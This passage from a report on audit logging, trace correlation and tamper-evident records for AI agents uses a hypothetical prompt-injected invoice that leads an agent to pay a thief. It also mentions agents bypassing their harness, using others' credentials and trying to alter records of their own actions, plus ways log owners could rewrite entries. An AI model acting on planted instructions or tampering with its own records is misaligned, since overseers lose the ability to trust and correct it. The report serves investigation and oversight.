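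OWASP's examples also differ from one another. Two of them record the same database query, but one has the query text under `tool_call.arguments` and the other has it in a list of `inputs` several levels down. One gives the operation as "tools/call", the general MCP command for using a tool, and the other gives it as "database_query". The correlation field, `correlation_uid`, identifies a single tool execution in one example and a whole trace in another. A search written for one example would miss matching events in the other, even though both follow the same standard.

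Microsoft's schema serves customers of Sentinel, its product for collecting and searching security logs. Each agent platform writes logs in its own format, so Microsoft uses parsers to translate them into one set of field names that analysts can search. Version 0.1.0 of the schema has fields for two agents in each event, a source and a target, which suits cases where one agent gives work to another. It also has fields for the user, the application, the model, the tool, the tokens and the agent's "thought process".

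Nearly all of the fields are optional. The only mandatory ones are a count of events, the start and end times, the product and vendor that reported the event, and the name and version of the schema. The source agent's identifier and name are recommended. A valid record of the false invoice could therefore show only that one event took place in the furniture maker's software between 09:14:03 and 09:14:04.

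Microsoft also set no fixed list of event types, because agents can do so many different things. This makes it easy to write a parser for a new platform. But one platform may record a payment as "tool_call" and another as "function_execution", so an analyst must know both terms to count the payments. A parser also cannot supply an account number that the original platform did not record.

### The same payment in two formats

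The furniture maker's payment shows what happens when a record moves from one family to the other. The execute-tool span below has a simplified layout and invented values. Its last two fields are present only because the harness's owner has turned on the recording of contents.

```json
{
  "traceId": "7c1e5a90d2b84f6ea3305b9c41d7e862",
  "spanId": "b6f0234e19ac7d58",
  "parentSpanId": "2ad94c7105e8b31f",
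  "name": "execute_tool send_payment",
  "kind": "INTERNAL",
  "startTimeUnixNano": "1777886043120000000",
  "endTimeUnixNano": "1777886044300000000",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "send_payment",
    "gen_ai.tool.type": "function",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_8Fq2",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
      "account": "NEW-4471",
      "amount": "48000.00",
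      "currency": "USD"
    },
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {
      "payment_reference": "PX-20931"
    }
  }
}
```

The OCSF event below follows OWASP's examples for the tool call and the trace, but uses the newer `ai_model` object for the model.

```json
{
  "category_uid": 6,
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "activity_id": 1,
  "activity_name": "Tool Execution",
  "type_uid": 600301,
  "time": 1777886043120,
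  "severity_id": 1,
  "status_id": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "version": "1.8.0",
    "product": {"name": "Invoice harness", "vendor_name": "Furniture maker"},
    "correlation_uid": "call_8Fq2"
  },
  "actor": {
    "user": {
      "uid": "agent-17",
      "name": "invoice-assistant",
      "type_id": 99,
      "type": "AI Agent"
    }
  },
  "ai_model": {
    "ai_provider": "example-ai",
    "name": "example-model",
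    "version": "2026-04-15"
  },
  "api": {
    "service": {"name": "bank-payments"},
    "operation": "send_payment"
  },
  "src_endpoint": {"hostname": "harness.internal"},
  "trace": {
    "uid": "7c1e5a90d2b84f6ea3305b9c41d7e862",
    "span": {
      "uid": "b6f0234e19ac7d58",
      "start_time": 1777886043120,
      "end_time": 1777886044300
    }
  },
  "unmapped": {
    "aos": {
      "step": {
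        "operation": {
          "tool": {
            "inputs": [
              {"name": "account", "value": "NEW-4471"},
              {"name": "amount", "value": "48000.00"},
              {"name": "currency", "value": "USD"}
            ],
            "outputs": [
              {"kind": "text", "text": "payment_reference: PX-20931"}
            ],
            "is_error": false
          }
        }
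      }
    }
  }
}
```

Most of the information survives, but some of it moves, and the translator has to add several values that the span did not contain:

| OpenTelemetry span | OCSF event | Effect of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| `traceId`, `spanId` | `trace.uid`, `trace.span.uid` | Kept |
| `parentSpanId` | Absent from OWASP's examples | Lost, and with it the link to the step that led to the payment |
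| Start and end in nanoseconds | Start and end in milliseconds | Kept, with less precision |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `api.operation` | Kept under a more general name |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `metadata.correlation_uid` | Kept, in a field that may hold other identifiers elsewhere |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | None | Lost |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `inputs`, under `unmapped` | Kept outside the standard fields |
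| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `outputs`, under `unmapped` | Kept, but the payment reference is now part of a line of text |
| No `error.type` | `status_id`: 1, "success" | Inferred from the lack of an error |
| Nothing | `activity_id`, `severity_id` | Chosen by the translator |
| Nothing | `actor`, `ai_model`, `src_endpoint`, `api.service` | Added from other spans or from the system's settings |

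The payment reference matters most for matching records because the bank has it too. The span stores it in a separate named field, but in the event it is part of a sentence, so software would have to extract it and could miss it if the wording changed slightly.

The agent and the model come from other spans, so a translation program needs the whole trace to fill them in. It must also split the model's name from its version, because OpenTelemetry puts both in one string and OCSF separates them. If the program cannot determine where the name ends, it may have to leave the version empty.

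A severity rating of 1 means "informational", which is reasonable for a payment that appears routine. Weeks later, the furniture maker knows that the payment was fraudulent, but its log still has that rating, the lowest above "unknown", so an analyst who filters out minor events will not see the payment. The "success" value could also mislead, because it means only that the tool ran without an error, which can be true of a fraudulent payment.

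Another translator could produce a different event from the same span and still follow OCSF. The schema's object for an API request has a free-form data field, so the translator could put the tool's arguments there instead of under `unmapped`. The translator could also choose a different activity number. OWASP uses the number for "create" in all its examples, including database queries that only read a record.

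### What investigators need and what the schemas offer

The table below compares the four schemas on seven kinds of information that someone investigating the false invoice would want. "Allows" means that the schema has a field for the information but does not require it. The OWASP column describes the published OCSF examples.

| Information | OpenTelemetry | OCSF with AI profile | OWASP | Microsoft Sentinel |
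|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | Allows; off by default | Lacks a dedicated field | Not in the examples | Allows, as general request details |
| Authority: for whom and with what permission | Lacks a field in the AI conventions | Allows user and authorisations | Agent fills the user field; no permission shown | Allows the user; lacks the permission |
| Tool arguments | Allows; off by default | Allows, as free-form data | Included, under `unmapped` | Allows, as general request details |
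| Result | Requires an error type on failure; the content is off by default | Allows status and response | Included, partly under `unmapped` | Allows result and error details |
| Model version | Recommends it for each model call | Recommends it within `ai_model` | Model identifier only, under `unmapped` | Allows the model's name; lacks a version field |
| Human approval | Lacks | Lacks a dedicated field | Not in the examples | Lacks |
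| Reasoning trace | Allows; off by default | Lacks | One line of reasoning, under `unmapped` | Allows "thought process" details |

Of these entries, only OpenTelemetry's error type is required, and only when a call fails. A company could therefore adopt any of the four schemas in full and still have no record of what its agent paid, to whom or on whose instructions. A regulator that wanted such records would have to specify the required fields as well as the schema.

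Human approval is the clearest gap, since a log with no field for approvals cannot show whether an agent obtained one. The missing entry would record who approved the payment, when, and exactly what they saw on the screen. An approval of "pay the timber supplier" is much weaker evidence than one that included the new account number.

Some harnesses already produce this information. Wang describes TrueForge, TrueFoundry's open-source harness, which reports approvals as separate events. Any company could copy such events into a custom field, but an outside investigator would then have to learn which field each company used and what it counted as an approval.

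A user's name is also not enough to establish who authorised an action. If the user field names the agent, as in OWASP's examples, the record may omit the clerk who gave it the task, but if the field names the clerk, the record may suggest that a person made the payment. An investigator needs both names and the permission that connected the agent to the clerk. Microsoft has separate fields for the agent and the user. OCSF has room for the user, the application and the authorisations, but each company has to decide where to record the agent.

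The fields for reasoning may hold quite different material. OpenTelemetry's message type for reasoning can contain only what the provider returns, which for some models is a summary. OWASP's example, "User requested customer information", reads more like a justification than a reasoning trace. Microsoft's field accepts any text about the thought process. If the furniture maker's record contained "paying approved invoice", an investigator would need to know whether the model wrote those words before the payment, a second model wrote them as a summary, or the harness composed them afterwards. None of these fields has a standard label for how the text was produced.

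## Can records from different vendors be combined?

Even when companies fill in the same fields, an investigator reconstructing an incident must still find every entry about the same task in their logs, ideally through a correlation identifier. A regulator who wants to know whether payment fraud against agents is becoming more common needs the companies' reports to use the same categories in the same way, because no such identifier links one company's fraud to another's.

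### Following one task from company to company

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, specifies how one program can pass a correlation identifier to the next. The program adds a line called `traceparent` to its web request. For the payment in the false invoice, the line would read:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90d2b84f6ea3305b9c41d7e862-b6f0234e19ac7d58-01
```

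The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace-id, which stays the same for the whole task. The next 16 are the parent-id, which identifies the step that sent the request. The final 01 means the sender may have recorded the step, and 00 would mean it had not.

The identifier then travels as follows:

1. The harness creates a random trace-id when the task begins and sends it to the bank with the payment order.
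2. The bank's server checks that both identifiers have the right length, contain only permitted characters and are not all zeros.
3. If the line is valid, the server keeps the trace-id and gives its own step a new identifier, with the harness's step as the parent.
4. When the server contacts another service, it sends the same trace-id, with its own step as the new parent-id.
5. If the line is missing or invalid, the server creates a new trace-id.

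An investigator can search every log for the trace-id and use the parent-ids to put the steps in order. A second line, `tracestate`, lets each monitoring product add its own identifiers, up to 32 of them.

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which has its own message format. The MCP project therefore documented a way to carry the same values in a part of the message called `_meta`. The MCP version of 28 July 2026 made this standard, according to *Distributed Tracing For MCP*, a conference talk summary on Sessionize. Langfuse, a company that sells monitoring software, says in its *MCP Tracing* documentation that the agent's side and the tool's side produce separate traces by default, so developers still have to connect them.

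The link between records can break at a company's boundary even when all the software works. A bank, for example, has good reasons to distrust outside trace-ids. W3C warns that an attacker could make monitoring data unusable by sending forged trace-ids that collide with real ones, or increase costs by marking every request for recording. A company can also use the trace-id to connect several requests from the same caller. The standard therefore allows services to restart traces, but asks them to do so as rarely as possible. A bank that restarts the trace could still log the incoming trace-id as an untrusted value, which would be enough for an investigator to link the records.

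Sampling also leaves gaps in traces. If two companies each independently keep one trace in a hundred, both will keep their traces of the same task only once in 10,000 times. The last digits of `traceparent` let the first company indicate its choice, but the second does not have to follow it. Some older systems also store only the last 16 characters of the trace-id, so an investigator who searches for all 32 will miss their entries.

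An uncooperative agent that can run its own programs can bypass the harness, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and send requests with no identifier or with one copied from another task. The `traceparent` line has no signature, so the receiver cannot tell whether an identifier was copied.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

A trace-id identifies a task but not who carried it out. The W3C standard forbids personal information in its two headers, traceparent and tracestate. Investigators also need an identifier for the agent and a record of what it was authorized to do.

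In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. They chose instances because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes, such as the deployer's name, safety documentation or earlier incidents. An aircraft's tail number similarly identifies one aeroplane and leads to its maintenance history. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs could link back to it, so an investigator who finds one could trace the rest.

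Existing identifiers are less specific than an ID for each agent instance. Chan and colleagues point out that an access token for a hotel booking service usually identifies a user or a device, and only to that service. An agent could send its own name with each request, but an attacker could send the same name. Before a bank can rely on an agent's ID, it has to know that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the instance making the request. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can largely establish these three things. The bank must also trust the author, because a dishonest deployer can put a valid signature on false statements.

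Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents handle money or contact people. They suggested that payment services could slow down requests without an ID but should still accept them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users.

In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. Standards bodies have since worked out more of the details. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs an identity. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://furniture.example/invoice-assistant`, and a short-lived credential to prove that the identifier belongs to it. The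 credential must never be exposed to the model itself, because a prompt injection could make the model disclose it.

When the agent acts for someone, its access token identifies the agent in the `client_id` field and the user in the `sub` field, which removes the ambiguity of a log with only one user field. The draft also requires the agent to turn a human's approval click in the harness's own window into a grant from a separate authorisation server, since the click alone does not count as authorisation. Investigators would then have a record of the approval outside the harness.

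The draft from Kasselman and colleagues lists what every audit log must contain at a minimum: the agent, the user if there is one, the tool, the requested action and whether the system allowed it, the time, a correlation identifier, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. The list does not include the model version or the tool's full arguments, so it complements the schemas for agent activity but cannot replace them. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and continues work on it under another name.

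The IETF approach described by Kasselman and colleagues identifies the program, whereas Chan and colleagues identify the session. One invoice assistant may handle thousands of sessions under the same program identifier, so an investigator using the IETF approach also needs the correlation identifier to find the right session.

Recording delegation between companies remains an unsolved problem. In an individual draft, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) observes that no single organisation sees the whole chain when agents hand work to agents at other companies. Each company's record has to fit with the others' and show who authorised the action, through which agents and for which person. Current methods for exchanging tokens can state that one party acts for another, but they do not let an outsider check that each agent passed on no more authority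 than it had, or that the person at the start of the chain stayed the same. In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026) propose a field called `delegation_chain` that would list the steps in a form others can verify. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another individual draft, counted several dozen competing proposals by July 2026 and found no standard for a portable record of delegation.

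Reece also describes a limit that no such record can overcome. If an agent can find its owner's password or a session left open, it can act without using the authority it was given. The delegation record will then be accurate but unrelated to the action. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents used other people's credentials.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments in February on a project to demonstrate existing identity standards with agents. They asked, among other things, how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The project would begin with agents inside a company and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, the ones a bank or Hugging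 Face would most want to identify. In a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported that NIST had received more than 600 formal responses and described the demonstration as still planned.

### Joining four logs

Suppose the furniture maker's invoice assistant runs on another firm's model. It uses a payments company's tool to look up the timber supplier's saved account, which differs from the one on the false invoice. The assistant then starts a sub-agent, run by the furniture maker's accounting-software company, to resolve the difference. The sub-agent treats the invoice as genuine and uses the payments tool to replace the supplier's account with the thief's.

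Four companies now have records. The table shortens the identifiers and gives each step's parent in brackets.

| Log | Event | Trace | Step (parent) | Agent | Other shared value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | Assistant asks for the saved account | 9e41 | a2 (a1) | invoice-assistant | None |
| Payments company | Tool returns the account | 9e41 | t1 (a2) | invoice-assistant | None |
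| Furniture maker | Harness asks the model for the next step | 9e41 | a3 (a1) | invoice-assistant | req-71 |
| Model provider | Model responds with a call to start a sub-agent | 5b08 | m1 (none) | Customer's account only | req-71 |
| Furniture maker | Harness starts the sub-agent | 9e41 | a4 (a1) | invoice-assistant | None |
| Accounting-software company | Sub-agent begins | 9e41 | b1 (a4) | account-checker | None |
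| Accounting-software company | Sub-agent asks to change the account | 9e41 | b2 (b1) | account-checker | CH-882 |
| Payments company | Tool changes the account | 9e41 | t2 (b2) | account-checker | CH-882 |

The investigator starts at the bottom, where the harm occurred. The parent of t2 is b2, in the accounting-software company's log. From there, the investigator follows b1 and a4 back to the furniture maker. The model provider started a new trace, so a search of its log for 9e41 finds nothing. But the provider returned a request number, req-71, which the harness saved, so the investigator can use it to match the two logs.

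Both calls to the payments tool have the same trace-id, so the payments company needs the agent field to see that the sub-agent made the change. If the access token also named the clerk as the user, the log would show that the sub-agent was acting for the clerk, but not that the clerk had asked for a new account number.

Suppose the payments company starts a new trace for every outside request, and the sub-agent's log leaves out the confirmation number CH-882. The investigator might then be able to match the records only by time. The sub-agent's log puts the request at 09:14:10, and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to three seconds either way, so the matching entry could be anywhere from 09:14:07 to 09:14:13. If the tool logs five calls a second, that leaves 6 × 5 = 30 candidates for one action.

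Other fields can narrow the search. If one call in ten changes an account, about three candidates remain, and a customer number would probably identify the right one. Without such fields, the possibilities multiply with each company, so two gaps of this size in a row produce 30 × 30 = 900 possible paths. More accurate clocks would also help a great deal. If they agreed to within a twentieth of a second, the window would contain an average of 0.5 unrelated calls.

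### What common report fields add

Analysts compare incidents using collections of reports, but the existing collections record different information. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared two public collections, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository. Only AIID had fields for a summary and the affected parties, and only AIAAIC had fields for the sector, the country and the system's purpose. Neither had a field for the software version, the severity or the cause, so an analyst could not use either one to count, for example, the serious incidents that followed a software update.

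Agarwal and Nene proposed a schema of 30 fields that covers all of these and eight kinds of harm. They added a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories, for infrastructure such as telephone networks and power grids. The taxonomy defines four levels of severity through examples. "High" includes major service degradation and "moderate" includes regional outages, so two companies could rate the same regional blackout differently. A threshold such as the number of customers affected would make the ratings easier to compare. The schema also has no field for the agent's tools or for a trace-id, so a regulator would have no direct way to find the activity records behind a report.

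Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed its list of key components as a template for mandatory reports. The list covers the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET also recommends that an independent agency investigate what a company could not have known when it reported. The furniture maker, for instance, could report the lost $48,000 at once but would need the model provider's help to explain why the agent had treated the email as genuine.

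*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including the OECD's common reporting framework. The OECD framework has 29 fields, seven of them required, and covers more kinds of information than the other 11. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, has seven fields, and the longest, from the security organisation MITRE, has 53. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for its version or for whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix a problem.

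Longpre and colleagues then built their own reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine the rest of the form, which has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reports of abuse material leave the system at this point, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal, and the person reporting receives guidance on which authority to contact.

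FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable report that the person filing it can send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. If the furniture maker reported the hidden white text and named the model, FLARE-AI would suggest sending the report to the model's developer and to others who might face the same attack. The person can also download the report without sending it to anyone. Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, because it does not format reports for particular regulators. They tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

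When one report goes to several databases, analysts who later combine the databases may count the same fraud several times unless every copy keeps a common report number. Correlation identifiers are therefore useful for reports as well as for activity records.

### Why counts mean little by themselves

According to Agarwal and Nene, AIAAIC listed 1,009 incidents and AIID listed 759 in September 2024. The difference is weak evidence of how many incidents occurred, because the two collections follow different rules. AIAAIC's entries included smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, waste from a Microsoft data centre and a copyright lawsuit over training data. Agarwal and Nene argue that the first two are not AI incidents, since no AI application caused them, and that the third may not fit the OECD's definition.

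Definitions of an incident also differ on near misses. Suppose the bank had blocked the $48,000 payment. AIID accepts near harms, so it could list the case. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and they call conditions that may lead to one a hazard. Under their definition, the blocked payment would count as an incident only if the agent had broken a policy.

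Even with an agreed definition, analysts need a rule for where one incident ends and the next begins. They could count the attack on Hugging Face as one incident, or as five if they treat each of the four accounts that agents entered on other services as a separate incident. If they counted by agent, the total would be about 700.

Interpreting a count of incidents also requires a denominator that measures how much people use agents. Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports of payment fraud in one year and 60 in the next. If agents handled one million payments in the first year and six million in the second, the rate fell from 20 per million to 10, although the count tripled. The rate also depends on the unit of use. If a new harness splits each payment into twice as many tool calls, the rate per tool call halves while the risk per payment stays the same.

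The number of reports also depends on how many incidents people notice and choose to report:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

A company with good logs may discover and report frauds that its competitor misses, which would make it look worse. If a new law doubles the share of incidents that companies report, the number of reported incidents doubles even if the risk stays the same. Regulators could partly check for these effects by auditing a random sample of activity records for unreported incidents.

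Activity records could supply the denominator for incident rates. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that governments could use statistics based on agent identifiers to learn how much agents operate in high-risk settings. A company could report how many payments its agents made each month without releasing any single record. Sampling does much less damage here than in an investigation, because a company that keeps a random one in a hundred traces can multiply its count by 100 to get a good estimate. But the totals are comparable only if companies use the same names for the same events.

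### What automated analysis can find

Analysts can use complete logs to find problems that don't appear in a summary of outcomes. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the complete logs, alongside the test's official answers, and judged whether each agent had deserved to pass. The researchers checked the results by hand.

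They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The test's score estimates how often an agent would complete a task five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents had averaged under 2% on them.

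Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to measure how often customers talked agents into breaking the airline's policy, such as by granting an improper refund. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had similar overall scores, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break policy about four times as often. For a company that lets agents handle payments, this difference could matter more than the overall score.

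These benchmark logs were easier to analyse than the records of a real incident, because the researchers had the full instructions, repeated attempts at each task and an official answer to compare with. An investigator of the false invoice might have only the harness's half of the exchange. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a language model cannot judge whether an agent cheated unless it sees everything the agent was told. They recommend testing the model's judgements against human labels on logs that were not used to write the model's instructions. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, likewise advise analysts to settle the purpose of the analysis first and to learn the full context in which the agent worked.

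Cost and format are further obstacles. The log of a long task can be a million tokens long, and analysts may have to run a model over it several times while they refine their instructions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this still costs less than running more tests, and that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than acting as an agent. They also want the makers of logging tools, which currently use different formats, to adopt compatible ones.

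For rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, they advise analysts to prioritize catching as many cases as possible, since people can check the alerts by hand. That works only if there are few false alarms. Suppose a million traces contain ten fraudulent payments. A model that finds nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other traces would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

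Common fields can make this manageable. An analyst could first use the same search for every company to select payments that went to new accounts and had no recorded approval. If that left 2,000 traces, including all ten frauds, the same model would raise about 20 false alarms. But the search would miss a case where the agent had saved the thief's account weeks earlier, because the account would no longer look new.

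## How far can activity records be trusted as evidence?

Suppose the furniture maker's harness log has an entry showing that the purchasing manager approved the $48,000 payment at 09:13, a minute before the agent made it. The furniture maker could use this entry to argue that it followed its own rules, so an investigator has to decide how far to trust the entry. Someone may have changed it after the fraud came to light. The entry may be intact, but a later entry recording that the manager withdrew the approval may be missing. The harness may have logged a false approval, perhaps because the sender of the email claimed that the manager had agreed. Or a program other than the harness may have written the entry.

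An investigator wants to know whether the records are unaltered and complete, who wrote them, and whether each entry was true when the software wrote it. Cryptography can largely establish who wrote the records and whether they have been altered. It helps somewhat in checking that they are complete, but is almost no help in checking that they are true.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a very different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes that are 64 characters long when written out. Nobody has published a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash.

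In a hash chain, the software combines each record with the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so take a toy function instead: multiply the previous hash by 31, add the amount of the payment, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. With a starting value of 0 and payments of $310, $48,000 and $75, the chain is:

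| Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| r(1) = 310 | 31 × 0 + 310 = 310 | 310 |
| r(2) = 48,000 | 31 × 310 + 48,000 = 57,610 | 781 |
| r(3) = 75 | 31 × 781 + 75 = 24,286 | 358 |

The log stores each hash with its record. Now suppose that someone changes the second payment to $4,800. An investigator who repeats the calculation gets 14,410, which leaves a remainder of 452 and does not match the stored 781. If the forger replaces 781 with 452, the third record fails, because its hash should now be 129 and the log has 358. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from the altered record to the end. (The toy function is easy to cheat, since a payment of $48,997 gives the same hash as one of $48,000. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.)

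The log's owner can recalculate the whole chain in moments, and the new hashes, 310, 452 and 129, would pass every check. A hash chain therefore protects against someone who can change one entry but not the rest, and not against the furniture maker, which controls the whole log and has the strongest motive to change it. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) criticises logs kept by an agent's operator because the operator can change them and no outside party vouches for them.

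But anyone who had written down 358 beforehand would notice that the chain now ends in 129. The usual defences against a dishonest owner work by storing the final hash where the owner cannot change it.

### Signatures, timestamps and transparency logs

To sign a record, its author uses a secret key to compute a value that anyone can check with a matching public key. The signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed the record since. If the bank signs its payment confirmation, the furniture maker cannot alter the account number without invalidating the signature. But if the furniture maker signs its own log, it can change an entry and sign the log again. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) add in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* that a signer can later claim that someone stole the key, or dispute the date of the signature.

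An outside timestamp makes the log harder to rewrite. The furniture maker sends the hash 358 to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the payments. If an investigator later obtains the token, a rewritten chain that ends in 129 will not match it. Someone careful could still cheat by preparing two versions of the log on the same day, getting a token for each, and showing the investigator only the more convenient one.

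A transparency log addresses this problem. It is a list, run by another organisation, that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The furniture maker registers a signed hash and gets back a receipt. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, explain that every auditor with access to the log sees the same history, so both versions would be visible. Such logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree, which keeps receipts short. Proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes. Because the log's operator may also be dishonest, Kühlewind and Birkholz would register records with several logs where the stakes justify it, and check that the logs agree.

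*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) estimates that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, while a request to an outside timestamping authority takes 50 to 200, and recommends sending requests in batches. If a company sends one batch an hour, anyone who controls the log can rewrite up to an hour of recent entries without detection. The furniture maker discovered the fraud after six weeks, too late to rewrite the entries about it undetected, but an intruder who hides each step as it happens could do so.

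### Two draft formats for agents

The documents by Birkholz and colleagues and by Sharif are Internet-Drafts, proposals submitted to the IETF, and each defines a record format for agents. They differ most in how they treat content:

| | Birkholz and colleagues | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | A whole session | One action or event |
| Types of entry | Messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning, system events | Tool calls and responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a human, errors, starts and stops |
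| Tool arguments and results | Full content | Hashes only |
| Reasoning trace | Full text, or encrypted text where the provider supplies only that | An optional hash |
| Time of each action | Optional | Required |
| Protection | A signature over the session (recommended) | A hash chain, with optional signatures and outside timestamps |

With the format from Birkholz and colleagues, an investigator could read the thief's account number directly from the log. But the format makes timestamps optional, so a valid record could still leave investigators to estimate when agents acted, as the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack had to. It also requires software to sign the record only when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints, and nobody can detect changes made before then.

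Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log to protect personal data, so a company that wants to keep the text has to store it separately. If the furniture maker kept no copy, an investigator could get the payment order from the bank, hash the same arguments and compare the result with the hash in the log. This works only if the two texts are identical, because "48000" and "48000.00" have different hashes. Hashing also doesn't fully protect personal data. Someone who knew the other arguments could find an eight-digit account number by hashing all 100 million possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

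A log written after a payment cannot show that any check came first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif's draft therefore requires the software to write one record of the authorisation before the agent moves money and another of the result afterwards. Sharif added this rule in August 2026, after developers who had built software on the first version pointed out the gap. Each record has a label for when the software wrote it, but a dishonest owner could write both records afterwards and label the first one "pre_execution". The draft prohibits this, but an investigator would need an outside timestamp to detect it.

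Sharif also provides for deletion, because people can have a legal right to have their data erased. The owner replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, so the rest of the chain still passes its checks. An investigator can see that a record was deleted and the reason the owner gave, but cannot check whether that reason was genuine.

Both formats are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards, and no IETF working group has adopted them. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless someone renews it, and the IETF asks people to cite it only as work in progress. The label "Standards Track" on both drafts refers to their intended status. Sharif's draft also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. Wider review would probably have caught this error.

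A valid signature shows who produced a record but does not guarantee that its contents are true, according to the security section of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues. Slides presenting the draft at an IETF meeting went well beyond this, promising "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". Kühlewind and Birkholz name the draft as their main candidate for recording conversations between users and agents, and IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists another draft that depends on it. A broader effort on auditing agents, IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), still had the status "Proposed" in late May.

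### Missing and false entries

Even if the furniture maker signs every record and registers its hashes with two transparency logs, its own log could still be missing the event that matters. A hash chain can expose the removal of a record from the middle, but not an event that the software never recorded. It may not expose a removal from the end either. In Sharif's format, each session starts a new chain, so an owner could delete a whole session without breaking any other chain. The owner could also cut off a session's last few records, because the format recommends a closing record but doesn't require one.

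Investigators can find missing entries in a log by comparing it with another organisation's records. If the bank lists 212 payments from the agent's account in May and the harness log lists 211, comparing the two shows which payment is missing from the harness log. This works only for actions that reach another organisation. If the agent saves a thief's bank details to its own memory, the bank and the email host have no record of it.

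False entries are harder to find. If the harness copied "approved by the purchasing manager" from the hidden text in the email, the company would sign, chain and register a false statement that would pass every check. Kühlewind and Birkholz discuss attestation, in which a computer produces evidence of which software was running and in what configuration. Attestation could show that the harness was genuine and that nobody had tampered with it, but a genuine harness with a design flaw would still record the false approval.

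The agent may also be able to influence its own record. METR and Redwood Research found that agents in the July 2026 incident had tried to alter records of their own actions. Sharif allows agents to write their own logs at the two lowest of five trust levels, and acknowledges that they could omit or change entries. For the higher levels, Sharif recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through, and reasons that this recorder has no incentive to falsify anything. That may be true of the software, but the furniture maker would run the gateway and does have an incentive. Sharif also suggests that an outside auditor or a separate compliance team keep an append-only copy of the log. This would protect the records the gateway sends but would not show what the gateway left out.

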